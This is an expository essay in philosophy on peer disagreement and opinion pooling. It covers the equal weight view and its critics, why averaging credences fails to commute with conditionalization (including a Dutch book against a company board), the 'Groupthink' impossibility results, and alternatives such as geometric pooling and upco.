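# Peer disagreement and opinion pooling: the equal weight view and the "Groupthink" problem

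## What the equal weight view asks you to do

Peer disagreement occurs when two people who are equally well placed to judge a question reach different answers. Philosophers who study it ask how each person should respond on learning the other's view. Opinion pooling, which researchers have studied formally since at least the 1960s, is the related problem of how to combine several people's probabilities into one set. The equal weight view is an answer to the first problem, on which you should give a peer's assessment the same weight as your own. Many readers think it also settles the second problem, because they take it to mean that people should average their probabilities.

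The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. A friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you don't, she turns out to be right as often as you are. Neither of you is unusually tired or has had more wine, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

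Put generally, you hold credence p in some claim, a peer holds credence q, and you have to decide what to believe next.

### Credences, evidence and peers

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. For example, you might be wondering whether it will rain tomorrow and whether tomorrow's match will be called off. There are four combinations, and philosophers call each one a possible world, meaning a way things might turn out, described in enough detail for the question at hand. You might have a credence of 0.3 in rain and no match, 0.2 in rain and a match, 0.1 in dry weather and no match, and 0.4 in dry weather and a match. Your credence in rain is the total for the two worlds where it rains, 0.5. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false, so a credence of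 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1.

Now you hear that the match is off. The Bayesian rule of conditionalization says that your new credence in a claim should be your old credence in it given what you have just learned. You strike out the two worlds in which the match goes ahead and rescale the remaining 0.3 and 0.1 so that they sum to 1. Your credence in rain rises to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. You can also get this result more quickly by using odds from the start. You thought a cancellation three times as likely in rain (0.6) as in dry weather (0.2), so you multiply the old odds by three.

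Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question when they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Elga's argument in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) depends on a different test. You count a friend as an epistemic peer about a claim if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken.

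Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) show why the "supposing" matters. Janice and Danny are students who sometimes get different answers to the same math problem. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong the other 20 percent, so they pass Elga's test. In the other example, someone who is very confident that global warming is happening thinks Taylor is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. But if Taylor denied it, this person would be 95 percent sure that the mistake was Taylor's. It is harder to say whether Taylor passes the test, because Elga wants you to ask the question before you have thought the issue through, or with your reasoning about it set aside, and the 95 percent comes from that reasoning.

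### The argument from the horse race

Elga's main argument starts with you and a friend watching a race between Horse A and Horse B. Beforehand, you think she is as good a judge as you are. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70 percent sure that you are right, you would have some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she misjudged it, and so some evidence that you are the better judge.

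If you gave yourself a 70 percent chance of being right each time you and your friend disagreed about who won a race, then over a hundred such races, treated as independent, you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would be more than 99.9 percent sure that you had done better than her overall, without having learned any of the results. You would have "discovered" that you were the better judge merely by noticing that she kept disagreeing with you. Elga calls this absurd, even if you are in fact the better judge. A similar argument rules out giving yourself less than 50 percent, which leaves 50 percent.

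Christensen reaches much the same conclusion by asking what explains a disagreement. Suppose two equally good forecasters study the same data, and one arrives at a 55 percent chance of rain, the other at 45. The first forecaster cannot argue that the data support 55 percent and that her colleague must therefore have made a mistake, because that assumes what is in dispute. Christensen's independence condition requires you to assess explanations of the disagreement independently of your reasoning on the disputed matter. To the extent that your own error then looks as good an explanation as your colleague's, you should move toward her view. Similarly, if two equally reliable watches show 4:10 and 4:20, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more.

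Sometimes you do have an independent reason to discount someone's opinion. If a friend is certain that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can give her opinion less weight because you know that parents tend to overrate their children.

### Elga's formula, and advisors who are not peers

Elga's official statement is more general than "fifty-fifty". Once you learn that an advisor has reached a different answer, your confidence in your own answer should match "your prior conditional probability that you would be right." "Prior" means before you thought the issue through and heard the advisor's view. If you thought it through years before you met her, it means what you would believe if you set that thinking aside. "Conditional" means given whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement, such as how much coffee each of you has drunk, how sure each of you felt,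 or how absurd you find her answer. The detailed steps of your own reasoning do not count as circumstances, because including them would reintroduce the dispute.

This handles a variant of the restaurant case in which you calculate a share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280. On Elga's view, you need not meet her halfway. Before doing the sum, you thought the two of you were equally likely to be right if you disagreed, but you would also have said that you were much more likely to be right if you disagreed *and* her answer struck you as insane. The second probability applies here. If you then learn that she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in about half of past disputes of that kind, your probability of being right returns to 50 percent.

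Christensen gives a slightly different explanation of a similar case, in which the friend's figure for a share is $450, more than the whole bill. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have no reason to think she made that check. High confidence alone would not be enough to dismiss her answer. Suppose a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and finding the ticket's entry number means adding up three long figures. You add them, see no match with the winning number, and remain 99.9999 percent sure that she lost. She adds them and announces that she won. One of you has made a mistake, and it could as easily be you, so your confidence should fall a long way.

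The equal weight view applies the same rule to advisors who are better or worse than you. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, cannot think straight in hot weather, and you are 80 percent confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in any hot-weather disagreement. When such a disagreement occurs, you should be 80 percent confident that she is mistaken. If you rate an advisor above yourself, you should be less than 50 percent confident that you are the one who is right.

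### What the opponents say

In a 2006 essay, Kelly rejected the whole approach. He argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement does not by itself make it irrational to keep your belief. Elga calls this the right-reasons view because it depends on who has read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies by returning to the restaurant case. Suppose $43 is correct, but 17 arithmetic whizzes at the table all get $45. Someone with ordinary arithmetic skills who remained fully confident in $43 would be grossly irrational, despite being right.

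Kelly later softened an earlier position. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and then sees one colleague after another reject it. The colleagues are wrong, but their verdict is still evidence, so the mathematician should become less sure. Kelly now defends a "total evidence view", on which the original evidence and the opinions of peers both count, in proportions that vary from case to case.

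Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once peers compare credences. Suppose you hold credence 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and your peer has misread the same evidence and holds 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, you should both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence was. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but one of you holds 0.7 and the other 0.9. You both move to 0.8 and apparently become reasonable, even though you both misjudged the evidence. Kelly accepts that a large enough group of independent peers can swamp the evidence, but he denies that two people can.

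*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies that equal weight is itself a version of the total evidence view, though the defense is only tentative for a person whose starting credence was not the rational one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether you responded rationally to the news from whether the credence you end up with is rational, two questions that Kelly's second example conflates. The pair at 0.8 may have treated each other's opinions properly and still hold an irrational belief, because neither has corrected the original misreading. Kelly anticipates this reply. He points out that in the first example, you and your peer would end up with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, yet yours would be reasonable and your peer's would not.

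Kelly also replies to the horse race argument that he never claimed you should be 70 percent confident in *every* disagreement, so it works against people who always give their own opinion extra weight, but not against his view. If a colleague's arguments in a seminar are weak week after week, you may reasonably stop regarding that colleague as a peer. Kelly concedes that being dogmatic could feel exactly the same to you. The central question is whether a difference you cannot detect can affect what you ought to believe, and Kelly thinks it can. His answer is not much help to someone who wants a rule to follow during a dispute.

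Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, finds both camps too simple. In her best-known case, which Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) reproduce in *Opinion Pooling*, you are counting the colleagues who will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so you conclude that four are going. Your colleague Harry replies that 2+2 does not equal 4. You should keep your answer, and Lackey takes this to count against the independence condition. She explains that you start with very high justified confidence and also have information about your own condition that you lack about Harry's. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, objects that such personal information would favor your view in every dispute where you began with high justified confidence, and that this licenses dogmatism. Elga can accept the verdict on Harry anyway. He notes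 that you may well not count someone who disputes 1+1=2 as a peer, and that there may be no fact about what you would believe if you set aside such basic reasoning.

The most familiar worry about the equal weight view is that it is spineless. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly everything interesting in politics and philosophy, so the view seems to require suspending judgment on all of it. Elga answers that such people are rarely peers in his sense. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga thinks that if Ann set aside her reasoning about the related questions too, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite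 opinion of Beth.

This lets you keep your convictions, but you end up deferring most to people who already share your outlook, as Elga admits. He also accepts that the view does require suspending judgment where the disagreement is narrower, and that if 99 real peers have independently reached a different answer, their opinions should swamp yours.

### Does equal weight mean averaging?

Kelly assumes that the equal weight view requires peers to average their credences. On his reading, if an agnostic has credence 0.5 that God exists and an atheist has 0.1, both should move to 0.3. Elga writes that the view "does not in general call for simply averaging", since you may count someone as a peer about arithmetic but not about euthanasia.

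Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, finds this denial inadequate. On its own, Elga's formula amounts to "conditionalize on what you learn about the disagreement", which a person whose prior was to ignore everyone else could follow perfectly. The equal weighting comes entirely from the definition of a peer. Elga's reason for refusing to average applies only to people who are peers on some subjects but not others. Wilson argues that for two people who are peers on everything, Elga offers no method except taking the midpoint of their opinions.

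Christensen is no more exact. He writes of coming close to "splitting the difference" and says he has no mechanism for working out how far to move. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, observed that the view's defenders had never stated a precise updating rule. They tried to write one, but immediately ran into a problem. Suppose one person gives four possibilities credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If the two are peers only about the first two possibilities, averaging those credences gives 0.325 and 0.225. If they leave the rest unchanged, the first person's credences add up to 1.25 and the second's to 0.75, when each set should add up to 1. The rule must therefore also specify what else to change, and even then it conflicts with learning from new evidence.

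The usual examples cannot show which pooling rule the equal weight view requires, because the credences in them are symmetrical around 0.5. The forecasters hold 0.55 and 0.45, and Kelly's disputants hold 0.8 and 0.2. Any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats a claim and its denial alike, must give 0.5 in both cases. The agnostic and the atheist, with credences of 0.5 and 0.1, are a better test. Averaging their credences and taking the geometric mean of their odds (1 to 1 and 1 to 9) both treat the two people equally, but the first method gives 0.3 and the second gives odds of 1 to 3, or 0.25.

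## How averaging fails when new evidence arrives

Averaging credences and learning from new evidence interfere with each other. Wilson shows this with a coin that two peers know is either fair or certain to land heads every time. One peer has a credence of 0.8 that it always lands heads, and the other has 0.2. They plan to average their credences, and they also see the coin land heads once.

If they average before the toss, both have a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. A coin that always lands heads is twice as likely to produce a head as a fair one, so seeing a head doubles the odds to 2 to 1, which is a credence of 0.667.

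Now suppose they watch the toss first. The first peer's odds go from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, a credence of 0.889. The second peer's go from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a credence of 0.333. The average credence is 0.611.

The two versions have the same people, starting opinions and toss, but they give different answers because averaging does not commute with conditionalization. The result depends on whether the peers average before or after learning the evidence. The gap is wider when the peers start further apart. Peers who start at 0.9 and 0.1 end at 0.565 if they average after the toss, and peers who start at 0.99 and 0.01 end at 0.507. Both pairs would have reached 0.667 if they had averaged before the toss. The gap arises because one toss moves someone who is nearly certain much less than it moves someone at 0.5.

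### How a board loses money for certain

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) shows that the same fault can cost a group money. The board of Acme Corp is considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the members give anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3. The other half reverse these numbers. Everyone thinks one factory's success has no bearing on the other's. The board averages its members' credences and accepts any bet with a positive expected return.

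A stockbroker offers a bet on both factories. Acme pays $20,000 and receives $37,000 if exactly one of them succeeds. The pro-anvil and pro-balloon members both put the chance of this at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. The average is also 5/9, which makes the expected payout about $20,556, so the board accepts.

A year later the anvil factory fails, so the first bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker now offers Acme a hedge that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if balloons fail. The members' average credence that balloons will fail is 1/2, so the hedge looks worth $18,500 and the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether balloons succeed or fail. If anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a hedge on balloons succeeding, at the same price and with the same result. She could announce the plan in advance, and the board's rule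 would still commit it to losing $1,000.

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss. It would not guarantee a loss for any member betting alone. A pro-anvil member would buy the hedge if anvils failed, and would then be certain to lose $1,000. But she would refuse the hedge that the stockbroker offers if anvils succeed. She thinks that outcome is more likely, and she expects to profit from it.

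The members' credences in the four possible outcomes show where the board goes wrong:

| | Both succeed | Only anvils succeed | Only balloons succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-anvil members | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Pro-balloon members | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Average | 2/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 2/9 |

When anvils fail, only the last two columns remain. Conditionalizing the averaged credences gives balloons a credence of 5/18 divided by 9/18, or 5/9. The board instead averages its members' updated credences in balloons, 1/3 and 2/3, to get 1/2. If it had used 5/9, it would have valued the hedge at about $16,444 and turned it down.

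The failure of anvils raises the board's credence in balloons because the members who doubted anvils, and have just been proved right, are also the ones who believe in balloons. Averaging has linked the two factories in the board's credences, although every member thinks they are unrelated. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who average their credences about a coin toss and the weather but still price some of their bets as if the two were unrelated. They lose $52.50 on a set of four bets, whatever happens.

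Averaging can also turn evidence against a claim into evidence for it. In an example from Jehle and Fitelson, two people both regard one claim as evidence against another. Learning the first claim would lower one person's credence in the second from 0.4 to 0.33, and the other person's from 0.7 to 0.69. If they average their credences first, learning the first claim would raise their shared credence in the second from 0.55 to 0.59.

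Unequal weights do not help if they stay fixed. *On the accuracy of group credences* (Pettigrew 2016) cites a theorem of Albert Madansky's about taking a weighted average of two people's credences. Averaging before they learn a piece of evidence gives the same result as averaging afterward only if one person has all the weight, they already agree on what the evidence would show, or they agree on how likely the evidence was. Wilson's peers meet none of these conditions. They assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to heads, and they disagree about the coin after seeing it land heads.

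### Three impossibility results

Perhaps some other pooling rule would do better. Russell and colleagues consider rules that give an answer whatever credences the members hold, for groups of at least two people and a finite number of possible worlds, at least three. They ask whether such a rule can commute with conditionalization and also meet other conditions that look reasonable:

- **Irrelevant Alternatives:** the pooled credence in a claim depends only on the individual credences in that claim.
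- **Unanimity:** if everyone has the same credence in a claim, the pooled credence in it is that number.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** there is no one person whose credences the group always adopts.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which credences.
- **Neutrality:** it makes no difference which world is which. If everyone's credences are rearranged among the worlds in the same way, the pooled credences are rearranged to match.

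"Groupthink" proves three results about pooling rules. Fact 1 is that no rule that commutes with conditionalization satisfies both Irrelevant Alternatives and Non-Dictatorship. Fact 2 is that no such rule satisfies all of Anonymity, Neutrality and Unanimity. Fact 3 is that, for a group of two, no such rule satisfies both Anonymity and Unanimity. Replacing each person with a bloc of people who agree extends the proof of Fact 3 to any even number of people, but it is less clear how to extend it to odd numbers.

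Fact 1 follows from older theorems. If everyone gives a claim zero credence, learning that it is false changes nobody's credences. A rule that commutes must leave the pooled credences unchanged too, so the pooled credence in the claim must have been zero. Carl Wagner had shown that only weighted averages satisfy both this zero-credence property and Irrelevant Alternatives, and a weighted average commutes only when one person has all the weight.

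You can check the proof of Fact 2 by hand. Suppose you and a peer have the credences in the first two rows of this table, and you both then learn that world 1 is not actual.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You, before | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Your peer, before | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Pooled, before | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |
| You, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Your peer, after | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
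| Pool first, then learn | 0 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Learn first, then pool | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The conditions determine the pooled credences. Before the evidence arrives, your credences in worlds 1 and 2 are the reverse of your peer's. Swapping the two of you and also swapping worlds 1 and 2 leaves all the credences unchanged, so Anonymity and Neutrality require the pooled credences in those two worlds to be equal. Unanimity sets the pooled credence in world 3 at 2/7, which leaves 5/14 for each of the others. Conditionalizing on the evidence, which rules out world 1, gives credences of 5/9 in world 2 and 4/9 in world 3.

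After the evidence arrives, your credence in world 2 equals your peer's in world 3, and vice versa, and you agree that world 1 has zero probability. By the same reasoning, the pooled credences in worlds 2 and 3 must now be 1/2 each. No rule can give both this answer and the earlier one. The argument extends to more than three worlds if you and your peer keep these proportions on three of them and agree about the rest. It extends to more than two people if everyone else holds the average of your credences and your peer's.

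Fact 3 needs a different argument, based on ratios. If a rule commutes, the pooled ratio between two worlds can depend only on the individual ratios between them, because those ratios are all that remains once people learn that one of the two worlds is actual. Russell and colleagues show that Anonymity and Unanimity then force the pooled ratio to be the average of the two people's ratios, when both are at least 1. Now suppose one person's credences in three worlds are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the other's are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The ratio of world 2 to world 1 is 1 for one person and 3 for the other, so the pooled ratio must be 2. The ratio of world 3 to world 2 must also be 2, for the same reason. World 3 should therefore be four times as likely as world 1. But both people think it is three times as likely, so the average is 3. (The 2014 draft gives this average as 2, a slip that does not affect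 the proof.)

### What peers have to give up

Philosophers who write about disagreement usually consider one claim at a time. For example, if you have a credence of 0.8 in a claim and your peer has 0.2, they ask what credence you should both end up with. Fact 1 rules out this approach for anyone who wants pooling to commute with learning and does not want to defer entirely to one person. The pooled credence in a claim must also depend on what the two of you think about other things. In the Acme case, you need to know both that everyone gives "exactly one factory succeeds" a credence of 5/9 and that the members disagree about which factory it will be.

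Fact 3 means two peers must sometimes abandon a credence they share. Geometric pooling, for example, gives "exactly one factory succeeds" a credence of 1/2. That keeps Acme safe, but Acme has to turn down a bet that every member wants to take. Jehle and Fitelson think a condition they also call unanimity should be uncontroversial for defenders of equal weight, since a rule for reducing disagreement should not create new disagreements. But their condition is weaker. It allows two people who agree on 5/9 to both move to 1/2, because they still agree afterward.

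### Does the argument apply to a single person?

Acme's members bet with the same money, but two friends who compare opinions usually don't, so it isn't obvious that a guaranteed joint loss should worry them. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss an example that Christensen published in 1991. He thinks the chance of rain is 25 percent, and his wife thinks it is 50 percent. A bookie gets him to bet $3 against rain to win $1, and gets her to bet $2 on rain to win $2. The couple loses a dollar whether or not it rains. Christensen thought it obvious that they could still reasonably disagree about rain. Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple with a joint bank account ought to talk before betting.

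Easwaran and Stern agree more with Rowbottom, but only for people who share a goal and can coordinate. If one member of the couple shops for a picnic dinner while the other buys a roast to eat by the fire, they should have agreed on a view about the weather first. Rival fossil hunters who don't care about each other's accuracy have no such reason to agree. By this standard, the Dutch book is a serious problem for Acme, but it does not apply to peers who only want to get their own credences right.

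Whether a single person who conciliates can be exploited depends on what she does after averaging. Suppose you average your credences with a peer's and adopt the result as your own opinion. In the Acme case, you then hold that balloons have a 5/9 chance if anvils fail. If anvils fail, you conditionalize and move to 5/9, so the stockbroker cannot exploit you. If your peer has done the same, you still agree, and averaging again would change nothing. But if you keep the two original opinions, update each one separately and then average again, you move to 1/2, as the board does, and the stockbroker can exploit you.

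Averaging can also cause problems as soon as you do it, if it is a separate rule that gives a different result from conditionalizing your earlier credences on your peer's opinion. Elga's formula avoids this. As Jehle and Fitelson point out, if responding to a peer is a case of conditionalizing, it cannot matter whether you respond to the peer or to the new evidence first, because conditionalizing on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order. But someone who follows Elga's formula by conditionalizing will not always end up at the average.

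Other objections to order dependence do not involve betting. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* defends the principle that the order in which you acquire evidence should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Kuan's *Beyond linear conciliation* (2020) describes two historians who disagree about whether a Polish barber was Jack the Ripper. Their shared credence that he was ends up at 0.67 if they average before seeing a new piece of evidence, and at 0.6 if they see it first. But the timing of the evidence has no bearing on who committed the murders. A colleague who wanted them to suspect the barber could also manipulate them by hiding the evidence until they had averaged.

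Wilson suggests that we might come to accept order dependence, but then raises a harder problem. If you see the toss and hear your peer's original opinion at the same moment, averaging doesn't determine what your new opinion should be. You could always average first, but Wilson thinks that would be arbitrary without an independent reason for it.

These objections seem stronger than the Dutch book as a case against averaging for individuals. In both versions of Wilson's story, the peers end up knowing what each of them originally thought and that the coin landed heads. If your credence should depend on what you know, 0.667 and 0.611 cannot both be right. Some philosophers have defended averaging by replacing conditionalization with an updating rule called imaging. But in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich calls the failure a "death penalty" for averaging as a way to form group credences,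 if one accepts the Bayesian approach.

### Changing the weights

One way to save averaging is to require only that peers end up near the average. Jehle and Fitelson show that peers can then satisfy the rules of probability, including conditionalization. They have to tolerate a gap of more than 1/16 in the example where averaging reverses the meaning of evidence, and more than 0.1 in other examples.

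Pettigrew keeps the exact average but changes the weights. He keeps the average because, if a group's credences are not some weighted average of its members' credences, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. He also thinks that both individuals and groups should conditionalize. Averaging and conditionalizing conflict only if the weights stay the same when evidence arrives, so he lets them change. By a theorem of Howard Raiffa's, each person's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

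In Wilson's example, the peer who started at 0.8 gave heads a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The peer who started at 0.2 gave it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Their weights started equal, so adjusting them in proportion to these probabilities gives 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average of their updated credences is 0.6 × 0.889 + 0.4 × 0.333, or 0.667, the same result they get by averaging before they update. At Acme, the pro-balloon members gave the failure of anvils twice the probability that the pro-anvil members did, so their weight rises to 2/3. The board's credence in balloons is then 5/9, and it refuses the hedge.

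The drawback is that the peers no longer count equally. Changing their weights is not unreasonable in itself, since the toss is some evidence about which of them was closer to the truth, but the shifts can be very large. Pettigrew discusses an objection from Julia Staffel about two polling experts, Nate and Ann, who have been equally accurate throughout their careers. Ann gives a claim 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it turns out to be true. Ann's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and Nate's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If Ann then gives another claim 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, the group's credence is 0.74, so Nate's doubts hardly count.

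Pettigrew accepts that this is counterintuitive, but replies that Nate can regain his weight just as quickly. He also compares the experts to a trick coin that you know lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. After 500 heads and 500 tails, you should think the two possibilities equally likely, and one more head should make you 0.8 confident that the coin favors heads. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because you know that one of the two hypotheses about the coin is exactly right. Nate and Ann's long records suggest instead that they are about equally good, and one more prediction should not do much to change that.

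Reweighting also requires you to know how people arrived at their opinions. Suppose two forecasters now hold 0.889 and 0.333. If they started at 0.8 and 0.2 with equal weights and then saw a head, their pooled credence should be 0.667. If they started at 0.889 and 0.333 with equal weights and have seen no new evidence, it should be 0.611. Because reweighting uses this history, it avoids the impossibility results, which concern rules that use only people's current credences. But it is hard to use when you only have a list of experts' current probabilities.

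## Choosing a rule to replace the simple average

If you have only people's current probabilities, geometric pooling is the closest replacement for the simple average. Other rules can do better, but they require more information, such as what evidence people have, how much of it they share, or how reliable their opinions are.

### Geometric pooling

To pool credences geometrically, you multiply everyone's credences in each possible world and take the nth root, where n is the number of people. The results usually add up to less than 1, so you then divide each by their total. When you are only considering a claim and its denial, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is how the agnostic and the atheist with credences of 0.5 and 0.1 got 0.25.

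Wilson's two peers start with odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 that the coin always lands heads. If they pool first, the geometric mean of their odds is 1 to 1, and seeing a head doubles it to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.667. If they see the head before pooling, their odds become 8 to 1 and 1 to 2. The geometric mean is the square root of 8 × 1/2, which is 2, so they reach 0.667 again. The order makes no difference because the head doubles both peers' odds, which doubles the geometric mean.

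At Acme, each group gives a credence of 2/9 to both factories succeeding and 2/9 to both failing. For each of the other two outcomes, one group has 4/9 and the other has 1/9, and the geometric mean of those is also 2/9. All four geometric means are equal, so each outcome gets a credence of 1/4 after rescaling. The board's credence in "exactly one factory succeeds" is therefore 1/2, which leads it to refuse a bet every member favors. Russell and colleagues stress that the board has to pool credences in the four outcomes. If it pooled credences in "exactly one factory succeeds" directly, it would get 5/9 and take the bet, and the stockbroker could exploit it again.

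Fact 4 in "Groupthink" gives a reason to prefer this kind of rule. According to this result, the only rules that commute with conditionalization and satisfy both Neutrality and Continuity are weighted geometric rules, which raise each person's credence to some power before multiplying. Continuity means that very small changes in people's credences never make the pooled credences jump.

The proof starts, like that of Fact 3, from the point that pooled ratios between worlds depend only on individual ratios. Neutrality adds that the same function, F, must turn individual ratios into pooled ratios for every pair of worlds. But ratios multiply. If world 1 is twice as likely as world 2, and world 2 is three times as likely as world 3, then world 1 is six times as likely as world 3. This has to hold for each person and also for the pool, so for two people

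F(r₁s₁, r₂s₂) = F(r₁, r₂) × F(s₁, s₂).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Cauchy showed in 1821 that a continuous function that preserves addition must be linear. Undoing the logarithms gives F(r₁, r₂) = r₁ᵃ × r₂ᵇ, where a and b are the two people's weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal. If we also require that people who agree about everything keep their credences, the weights must add to 1, and the result is ordinary geometric pooling.

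One drawback of geometric pooling is that each person has a veto. If one person gives a world zero credence, the group must too, however likely everyone else thinks it is. This is an advantage when the zero comes from good evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people considering two coin tosses. Both start with a credence of 1/3 in two heads, 1/3 in two tails, and 1/6 in each mixed sequence. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Geometric pooling gives "heads, then tails" a credence of 1, which is correct. Averaging gives it only 1/3 and leaves 2/3 for sequences that one of them has ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart use results like this to argue for geometric pooling. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that people who can tell each other their credence in every sequence could more easily tell each other what they saw.

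In a more realistic case, you and your peer share your opinions about how biased the coin is, having both started with no view about this. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your peer sees 30 heads in a different 100. Averaging your credences produces two peaks, near 70 percent and 30 percent, although your combined evidence of 100 heads in 200 tosses suggests that the coin is fair. Geometric pooling produces one peak, at 50 percent, but it is flatter than it should be, as if the two of you had seen only 50 heads in 100 tosses. If your priors differ, geometric pooling also mixes your peer's prior with yours, when you might only want your peer's data.

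Geometric pooling is therefore best for people who have the same evidence and interpret it differently.

### Updating one shared prior

A group can also choose one set of credences, C\*, and conditionalize it on the group's evidence, E, so that its credence in a claim A is C\*(A given E). Russell and colleagues call this the Fixed Prior rule. E can include only what every member is certain of, or everything that any member is certain of. The rule commutes because conditionalizing on E and then on something new gives the same result as conditionalizing on both at once.

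The group can get its prior by drawing lots among the members, spreading credence evenly over the worlds, or pooling the members' own priors. At Acme, an even spread gives each outcome 1/4, so the board refuses the first bet. If the board instead averages the members' starting credences once and conditionalizes after that, it accepts the first bet and then refuses the hedge. Either way, it avoids the guaranteed loss.

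The trouble is that once the group has its prior, the rule counts only what people are certain of. Suppose Acme starts with an even spread and every member later becomes 99 percent confident in anvils. Nobody has ruled anything out, so the board still gives anvils a credence of 1/2. If every member becomes certain, its credence jumps to 1. The rule ignores most of what people think, along with any evidence that changes their credences without making them certain of something.

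Neutrality does not help, because it requires spreading credence evenly, and the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If Acme split "both fail" into two ways of failing, it would have five outcomes, and its credence that both factories fail would rise from 1/4 to 2/5.

This approach is best for a group that can agree on its priors in advance and keep a record of its evidence, such as a research team planning a study. Someone who comes across a list of experts' probabilities usually knows neither the experts' priors nor their evidence.

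### Upco

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule for peers who have separate evidence. They call it upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". You multiply the credences in each possibility and rescale, but you don't take a root. In terms of Fact 4, everyone has a weight of 1. If you have credence p in a claim and your peer has q, your new credence is

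pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

In other words, you multiply your odds by your peer's odds.

Upco comes from conditionalization. When your peer reports a credence, you should multiply your odds by how much more likely that report was if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose your peer reports credences in tenths, and you think the chance of each report is proportional to the number reported if the claim is true, and to 1 minus that number if it is false. A report of 0.9 then has a chance of 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false, so you multiply your odds by 9, which is the same as multiplying them by your peer's odds of 9 to 1. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so upco can also fit a cautious peer who nearly always reports something close to 0.5.

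If you and your peer both have a credence of 0.9, upco gives odds of 81 to 1, or about 0.988. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when a pooled credence is more extreme than anyone's original credence, which averaging can never produce. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97 percent confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently. The colleague is 96 percent confident in the same dosage. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has confirmed the answer. Upco would raise the doctor's confidence to more than 99.8 percent.

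Upco treats a credence of 0.5 as no information, so the agnostic at 0.5 would move all the way to the atheist's 0.1, and the atheist would not move. Easwaran and colleagues still count this as equal weight, because swapping the two people would not change the result. Giving the agnostic's credence no influence makes sense if the agnostic has never looked into the question, but much less sense if the agnostic has studied a lot of evidence and found it evenly balanced.

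#### Which possibilities to pool over

Suppose two people each think a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Their odds are 1 to 5, so upco gives 1 to 25, or a credence of 1/26, although neither has a reason to change their mind. The reply is that they should pool over all six faces. Each face then gets 1/6 × 1/6, and rescaling returns it to 1/6.

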